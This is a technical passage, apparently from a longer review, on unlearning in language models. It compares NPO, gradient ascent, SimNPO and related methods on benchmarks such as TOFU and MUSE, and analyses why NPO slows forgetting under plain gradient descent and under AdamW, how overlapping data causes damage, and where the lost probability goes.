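Gradient ascent did not collapse completely either. Dorna and colleagues tuned its retain weight between 1 and 10, and the chosen run kept 79% of the original utility. This partly answers the question that the 2024 experiments left open. At least on this small model, a well-chosen retain loss can prevent the worst damage from gradient ascent, and NPO's benefit is then that it keeps 99% of the utility instead of 79%.

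Leaving out privacy reverses much of the ranking. Gradient ascent moves from last to first and SimNPO from first to sixth, while NPO is fourth in both rankings, tied with two other methods when privacy is included. The same formula gives the retrained model a score of 0.47 without privacy, although Dorna and colleagues' table repeats its overall score of 0.58 there. Six of the eight methods score above 0.47, so a model can rank higher without privacy by forgetting more than retraining would. That is reasonable if the aim is to erase as much as possible, as Wang and colleagues prefer, but wrong if the aim is to imitate the retrained model.

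The tuning procedure also affected the result. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings using only the forgetting and utility scores, since the privacy score requires a retrained model. This rule favours settings that forget too much. NPO's grid included such settings, and another of its 27 runs might have scored better on privacy. SimNPO's chosen run did worse than NPO's on the tuning criterion but won overall because its forgetting score of 0.32 happened to be close to the retrained model's 0.31.

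They also tested the measures on 60 models, half of which had learned the relevant facts. The truth ratio, on which forget quality depends, separated the two groups slightly better than extraction strength did. It was less reliable when they briefly retrained unlearned models on the forget set, because it often recovered faster in those models than in a model that had never seen the facts. A high forget quality is therefore good evidence of what a model currently shows, but weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

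### Comparisons in 2026

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proposes training a model to imitate a copy of itself whose attention is less focused, so that the copy recalls facts poorly but still writes fluently. Its main TOFU comparison uses Llama-2-7B-chat and a different pair of scores, both out of 100. The forgetting score is a harmonic mean of five measures, including the variety of tokens in the output. All the methods below include a retain loss.

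| Method | Forget05, utility | Forget05, forgetting | Forget10, utility | Forget10, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75.9 | 3.2 | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.3 | 3.9 | 50.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 56.6 | 73.3 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.0 | 77.2 | 0.0 | 74.3 |
| Attention smoothing | 73.6 | 77.6 | 73.8 | 78.7 |

NPO reduced the model's utility by about a quarter on both tasks but did far better than gradient ascent. Attention smoothing reduced utility by less than 3%. By the average of the two scores, NPO ranked lower on Forget05 than a method that trains the model toward maximum uncertainty, but it beat that method on Forget10.

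Gradient ascent's forgetting score is close to zero here, whereas it was the highest in *OpenUnlearning*, probably because this score includes a measure of token variety. A model that repeats one word has stopped stating the forgotten facts, but its variety is close to zero, which pulls the harmonic mean toward zero. NPO's score of 73 means that its variety measure was at least 35 out of 100, so on average its output was not this repetitive.

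However, NPO forgot too little on all three Llama 3 models by Yin and colleagues' margin measure, and it forgot too much by Dorna and colleagues' measures.

NPO does worse when unlearning requests are repeated. The *Attention Smoothing* experiments removed 5% or 10% of TOFU's authors at a time until half or 90% were gone. NPO's scores were fairly good at first and then declined markedly, while gradient ascent collapsed almost at once. Zhang and colleagues reported success with NPO on Forget50 and Forget90, but they removed all the targeted authors in a single run with a carefully chosen retain weight.

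NPO did worst when the target was knowledge from the model's original training. There, the model had to forget a small group of real people it knew well, and the examples to retain were about a second group of comparable people.

| Score | Before unlearning | Gradient ascent + retain loss | NPO + retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on comparable people | 61.4 | 21.8 | 21.4 |
| Forgetting | 36.8 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
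| Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 75.5 | 27.1 | 69.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 63.8 | 58.8 | 53.5 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 56.6 | 51.4 | 38.4 |

On questions about the comparable people, NPO did as much damage as gradient ascent. It preserved mathematical ability (GSM8K) far better but did worse on general knowledge (MMLU) and science (ARC-Challenge). A plausible explanation is that GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, which a model that degenerates into repetition cannot do, while the other two only require it to pick an answer. If so, NPO protected the ability to write coherent text but lost more knowledge than gradient ascent did.

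## How far the guarantee carries over to language model training

Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers logistic regression with plain gradient descent, nearly orthogonal forget inputs and no retain loss. Language model unlearning usually meets none of these conditions. Even where the theorem holds, it only bounds how fast the model changes, not how much a given amount of forgetting damages it.

### The same path at a different speed

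As noted earlier, NPO and gradient ascent take the weights along the same path when there is one forget example and the steps are very small. To prove this, write g for the gradient of the answer's log-likelihood, ∇log π_θ(y|x). Gradient ascent moves the weights at velocity −g and NPO at velocity −Wg. Now define a new clock for NPO,

s(t) = ∫₀ᵗ W dt′.

Since ds/dt = W, the chain rule gives dθ/ds = −g, which is the equation for gradient ascent. NPO at time t therefore has the same weights that gradient ascent had at time s(t). In the one-example model with β = 0.1, NPO takes until time 762 to reach the weights that gradient ascent reaches at time 50. Because their weights are the same, the two models give the same answers and have the same utility.

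In this case NPO is only a form of early stopping, which can't help if every point on the path is bad. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) describes what may be such a case. The aim was to remove the ability to solve three categories of mathematics problems from a model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Gradient ascent on all the weights removed much of this ability, but it also lowered scores on other mathematics categories by more than ten points. With a retain loss, at a strength that preserved other abilities, the model still solved 44 of the 150 target problems, compared with 45 before. The experiment did not include NPO, but merely slowing down the same updates would not have produced a better compromise.

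The same holds for a single step. As with the G-effect, W scales an example's forgetting and its damage equally, so the damage per nat forgotten doesn't depend on W.

Chen, Lin and colleagues overlook this cancellation in *Graph Unlearning Meets Influence-aware Negative Preference Optimization* (2025). They train graph neural networks to forget some of the links in a network, such as a citation graph. They state in a lemma that performance on the retained links declines slowly once the forgotten links are far less likely than before, because W is then small. This is true per training step, but forgetting slows by the same factor.

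In Chen and colleagues' own pilot study, as the model forgot more links in the DBLP citation data under NPO, both scores for predicting retained links fell, along with those links' probabilities. They attribute this to structure shared by the forgotten and retained links. When they chose only highly influential links to forget, the retained links' probabilities stayed stable. This suggests that the choice of examples affects the trade-off between forgetting and retention, which a uniformly smaller W cannot change.

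### What changes the path

With several forget examples, NPO follows a different path from gradient ascent when the examples have different weights. In the earlier example of two answers with gradients of different lengths, when the harder answer's log-probability had fallen by 50 nats, the easier one's had fallen by 200 under gradient ascent but only 64 under NPO. Suppose each nat of forgetting, on either answer, raises the retain loss by 0.01. Gradient ascent then raises it by 2.5 and NPO by 1.14, although the harder answer is equally forgotten. NPO has a better trade-off here because it puts less weight on lowering the probability of an answer that is already forgotten.

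A retain loss changes the path even with one forget example. If λ is the weight on the retain loss, the combined gradient is Wg + λ∇L_RT, which points in the same direction as g + (λ/W)∇L_RT. NPO therefore behaves like gradient ascent with a retain weight that increases during training. At β = 0.1, this effective weight is ten times its starting value once an answer's log-probability has fallen by 29 nats, and 75 times once it has fallen by 50. One could raise the retain weight by hand in gradient ascent, but NPO adjusts the balance separately for each forget example.

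These effects need large changes in log-likelihood. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and made it forget 200 random images. They tuned each method until its loss on those images matched that of a model retrained without them. NPO and gradient ascent, both with a retain loss, then performed almost identically. Their KL divergences from the retrained model on the forgotten images were 0.054 and 0.057, and both classified 90.4% of test images correctly. The retrained model's loss on the forgotten images was only 0.17 nats, so at β = 0.1 a typical W stayed above 0.99.

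The log-probability of text answers can fall much further, and the methods did differ on them. Zhao and colleagues also ran both methods for ten epochs on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives the average KL divergence per answer token from the retrained model.

| Task and method | Forgotten questions | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forget01, gradient ascent + retain loss | 3.49 | 0.69 |
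| Forget01, NPO + retain loss | 1.69 | 0.14 |
| Forget05, gradient ascent + retain loss | 5.32 | 1.18 |
| Forget05, NPO + retain loss | 1.37 | 0.78 |

NPO ended closer to the retrained model on both sets of questions, but gradient ascent may have been just as close at an earlier epoch and then overshot. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a small classifier is stronger evidence that NPO takes a better path, because they compared whole curves of forgetting against damage.

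### AdamW and the fading steps

The theorem assumes that a smaller gradient produces a smaller step. This is true of plain gradient descent but not always of AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models.

For each of the network's weights, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient. At each step, m keeps 90% of its old value and v keeps 99.9%, with the standard settings. After a correction for starting both averages at zero, the step is

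η · m/(√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which is negligible here. If every gradient becomes a hundred times smaller and stays that way, m and √v both eventually become a hundred times smaller too, and the step returns to its original size. Over a long enough run, AdamW can therefore undo NPO's slowdown.

AdamW takes a long time to bring the steps back to full size, because v averages squared gradients over about a thousand steps. If W is 1 for the first ten steps and 0.01 from then on, the later steps under plain gradient descent are 1% of full size. Under AdamW, they are about 3% at step 100, 13% at step 1,000 and almost 100% at step 10,000.

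In a real run W keeps falling, which offsets part of this recovery. The next table applies AdamW's rule to the one-example model with β = 0.1, where a full-size step lowers the answer's log-likelihood by 1 nat. It leaves out ε, the lag in m, random variation between batches and any change in the learning rate.

| Steps | Gradient ascent | NPO, plain gradient descent | NPO, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
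| 100 | 100 | 29 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 73 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 | 133 |

AdamW makes little difference over 100 steps, but in the long run it makes the drift grow linearly instead of logarithmically. Every thousand steps, the large early gradients lose 63% of their contribution to v, so √v falls by about 39%. For the steps to stay the same size, W must also fall by 39%, which requires the answer's log-likelihood to drop by 0.5/β nats. The drift settles at this rate, which is 5 nats per thousand steps at β = 0.1, because a faster drift would make W fall faster than √v and shrink the steps, while a slower one would let them grow.

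NPO is still 200 times slower than gradient ascent in this model, but no longer exponentially slower. The rate also depends on how much of v is kept at each step. Some language model training keeps only 95%, and NPO would then drift by about a quarter of a nat per step.

Eventually √v falls below ε, and the steps start to shrink again. If a gradient of length 10 is spread evenly over 7 billion weights, this happens after roughly 14,000 steps.

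Most published NPO runs are far shorter than that. Zhang and colleagues took about 125 steps on Forget10 with batches of 32, so v would have preserved most of the fading. They also reduced the learning rate after the first epoch, which shrank the steps further. Their 2,000-step classifier runs used plain gradient descent, so they don't show how NPO behaves in a long run with AdamW.

A retain loss reduces the problem. The retained examples also contribute to v, and their gradients do not shrink with W. As the forget gradient shrinks, √v stays at the level set by the retain gradient, so AdamW does not scale the forget gradient back up.

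One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments fits this. They ran SimNPO with a retain loss for 500 steps of Adam, which is AdamW without weight decay. When the network had to forget a whole digit, SimNPO's weights on the forget examples, evaluated at the retrained model, were around 0.0001, and the final outputs were nearly identical to the retrained model's. The forget term had almost no effect by then, and Adam had not restored it. The close match doesn't count in SimNPO's favor, though, because the retrained model was itself produced by 500 Adam steps on the retained images from the same starting point.

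AdamW also preserves the relative weights of the forget examples, because it rescales the update to each parameter by the same factor for every example in the batch. An answer with W = 0.9 still counts 90 times as much as one with W = 0.01. AdamW is therefore more likely to weaken NPO's slowdown than its focus on what the model has yet to forget.

### Two leverage matrices

The theorem's strictest assumption is that the forget inputs barely overlap with one another, and the theorem leaves out retained inputs. Zhao and colleagues analyse how far an unlearned model ends up from the retrained one when forget and retain data overlap. They start with linear regression, where a model with weights θ predicts x·θ and the loss is half the squared error.

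Let the rows of X_f and X_r be the forget and retain inputs, n the total number of examples, and λ the strength of a penalty on large weights. The curvature of the retain loss is

H = X_rᵀX_r/n + λI.

Its inverse is large in directions that the retained data hardly constrain. The analysis rests on two matrices built from it:

K_ff = X_f H⁻¹ X_fᵀ and K_rf = X_r H⁻¹ X_fᵀ.

K_ff is the forget self-leverage. Its diagonal entries measure how distinctive each forget example is, given the retained data. K_rf is the retain cross-leverage, which measures how much a push on each forget example changes the predictions for retained examples.

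Gradient ascent with a retain loss minimizes the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss. At the minimum, its predictions on any set of inputs a differ from the retrained model's by

(ρ/n) K_af (I − (ρ/n) K_ff)⁻¹ e,

where K_af = X_a H⁻¹ X_fᵀ, and e contains the retrained model's errors on the forget set. For NPO, the difference is approximately

(ρ/n) K_af (I − (ρ/n) W K_ff)⁻¹ We,

where W is now a diagonal matrix with one gradient weight per forget example. The formula for gradient ascent is exact in linear regression. The one for NPO is an approximation, because Zhao and colleagues hold each weight at its value at the retrained model. They define the weight as half of W, which only rescales ρ.

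To illustrate the effect of W, take a case with one forget example, where ρ = 1 and e = 1. Suppose the self-leverage divided by n is 0.5 and the cross-leverage to some retained example divided by n is 0.2.

| | Gap on the forgotten example | Gap on the retained example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| NPO + retain loss, W = 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.021 |

NPO reduces both gaps about 19-fold, but the gap on the retained example is still 40% of the gap on the forgotten one. That ratio comes from the overlap between the inputs, which W doesn't change. NPO is also stable over a wider range of settings. Gradient ascent no longer has a minimum once ρ reaches 2, while NPO with W = 0.1 keeps one until ρ reaches 20.

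In this formula, the gap is zero when W or ρ is zero, so the way to match the retrained model exactly is to drop the forget loss and train on the retained data until convergence, which amounts to retraining. But language model unlearning stops long before convergence, and a short run on retained data alone would leave the model able to give most of the answers it is meant to forget, so some forget loss is still necessary.

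### Testing the gap formula

Zhao and colleagues compared forgetting 200 random MNIST images with forgetting every image of one digit, about 400 in all. The table gives the typical difference from the retrained model in each of the network's ten output scores.

| Method, with retain loss | Random images, forget / retain | One digit, forget / retain |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.010 / 0.009 | 0.038 / 0.031 |
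| NPO, β = 0.1 | 0.010 / 0.009 | 0.032 / 0.025 |
| SimNPO, β = 2.5 | 0.005 / 0.004 | 0.009 / 0.009 |

NPO did not change the gaps for random images and reduced them by less than a fifth for a whole digit. In related runs, NPO's average weight at the retrained model was 0.99 for random images and 0.79 for one digit, so we should expect little damping.

SimNPO's smaller gaps here came from its larger β, not from dropping the reference model. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two methods' β values, the average weight for one digit became 0.0008 under NPO and 0.78 under SimNPO, and each method behaved as the other had. This doesn't settle Fan and colleagues' argument about memorized answers, because their experiments varied how well the model knew different parts of the forget set.

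To test the formula, Zhao and colleagues extended it to neural networks with a local approximation. They compared predicted with actual gaps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, they trained only a small network on top of fixed image features. For NPO, the correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 on forgotten images and from 0.72 to 0.95 on retained ones.

However, they started each search for a solution at the retrained model, and every solution lay within 0.005 units of it in weight space, while the original MNIST model was more than 3 units away. When they started one gradient-ascent run from the original model, as real unlearning must, it settled at a different solution and the correlation on forgotten images was about zero. The formula is therefore better at explaining why overlap causes damage than at predicting the outcome of an actual run.

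On TOFU, approximate leverage scores computed from the model before unlearning gave some indication of which retained questions NPO would disturb most, with rank correlations of 0.49 on Forget01 and 0.26 on Forget05. For the forgotten questions, the correlations were 0.00 and 0.21. Simpler measures, such as an example's loss or gradient length, worked about as well.

### When the right answer is to change almost nothing

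Overlap can also make lowering the forgotten answers' probability the wrong goal. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a model retrained without it should be about as accurate on it as on new data, so a method that pushes this accuracy toward zero moves away from the retrained model. *Ascent Fails to Forget* proves that, for a forget set of size |F|, the chance that the retrained model's two accuracies differ by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2|F|ε²). With 1,000 forgotten images, for example, the chance of a difference of five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%.

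The same work analyses logistic regression with an exponential loss, using a method that minimizes the average retain loss minus the average forget loss. Suppose 80 of 800 retained examples and 20 of 200 forgotten ones share a feature that points to the same label, and the penalty on the weights has strength 0.01. The original and retrained models both give this feature a weight of 1.75, because it is equally common in both sets. In the combined loss, the feature's two averages cancel, leaving only the penalty, which pulls the weight to zero.

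NPO's fading gradient helps here, but only with a large β. If we treat the exponential loss as a negative log-likelihood and replace the forget term with NPO, the final weight is 0.24 at β = 0.1 and 1.29 at β = 10. The correct weight is still 1.75.

If the feature is rarer in the forget set, appearing in 8 of the 200 examples, the original weight is 1.67, the retrained weight is 1.75 and the descent–ascent weight is 1.43. Descent–ascent therefore lowers the weight, while retraining raises it. This mismatch depends on keeping the penalty strength fixed while averaging over fewer examples. If the penalty is rescaled as Zhao and colleagues do, the retrained weight is 1.61, and descent–ascent moves the weight in the right direction but too far, to 1.30.

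Further training on retained data can't always repair the damage. *Ascent Fails to Forget* gives an example with 14 data points, four of them at the same position, in which a small network has to forget two of those four. A model retrained without those two classifies 11 of the remaining 12 correctly. In the descent–ascent loss, the two forgotten points cancel the two retained points there, so that position has no effect on the loss. The best solution under this loss classifies only 10 of the 12 correctly and lies in a local minimum that fine-tuning does not escape. Under NPO, the cancellation would be incomplete once the weight W had shrunk.

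How much this matters depends on the data. Nobody can infer an invented TOFU author's birthplace from the other authors, so a retrained model lacks that fact. Real documents overlap more, and on MUSE even the retrained model could answer some questions about news articles that were not in its training data.

### Where the lost probability goes

The theorem concerns a two-label classifier, where any probability one label loses goes to the other. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and NPO doesn't specify which of them should gain probability.

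*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) restates Ren and Sutherland's result that, in a softmax classifier with fixed inputs, a gradient step that lowers one class's probability raises that of the most likely other class. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the lowered class was already unlikely.

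The table shows one such step, with a step size of 1 for the token scores, in a model with three possible tokens.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After pushing down C | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down A | 0.882 | 0.107 | 0.011 |

Pushing down the unlikely token C has little effect on C's own probability, which was already close to zero. Most of the change is probability moving from B to A, although B was not a target. Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a three-class model on one class and then pushed down a second. The probability of the third class fell as well. In DPO training of GPT-2 and the larger Pythia-2.8B, the model's most confident responses also became more likely.

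A memorized token starts as the model's most likely choice, so unlearning at first spreads its probability across the alternatives. Once another token becomes more likely, further updates mainly raise that token's probability. NPO weakens these later updates, but only slowly for short answers.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* examines the consequences for unlearning, using Forget10 and Llama 3.2 1B. One TOFU question asks what language Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in, and the memorized answer is that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the probability score of that answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word overlap with the model's reply fell from 1.00 to 0.20. The model still named the language, replying "She mainly writes in English."

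This example is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that had never read about the author might well guess English too. The average results are more convincing. The researchers sampled many answers from the original model and grouped them by probability, and another language model judged how close each answer was in meaning to the memorized one. The most probable group was closest to the memorized answer. The NPO-trained model's answers scored only slightly below that group and considerably above the retrained model's.

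They also tracked the probabilities of these groups during training. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most probable alternatives at first gained probability. Gradient ascent later made them unlikely, along with everything else, while NPO preserved them. The drawback of NPO's stability is therefore that once the exact wording has become unlikely, W is small and the loss barely changes the model any further, even if a paraphrase still reveals the fact.

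The remedy proposed in the same work is to unlearn the model's own likely answers as well. One version lowers the probability of the most likely tokens at each position, along with that of the memorized token. Another samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. On Forget05 with an 8-billion-parameter model, the sampling version scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, compared with 0.53 for NPO. On Forget10, the gain was only from 0.63 to 0.64. In tests of hazardous knowledge from WMDP, both methods reduced accuracy on biosecurity questions to about chance, but general-knowledge accuracy fell from 58% to 54% with the sampling version and to 44% with NPO.
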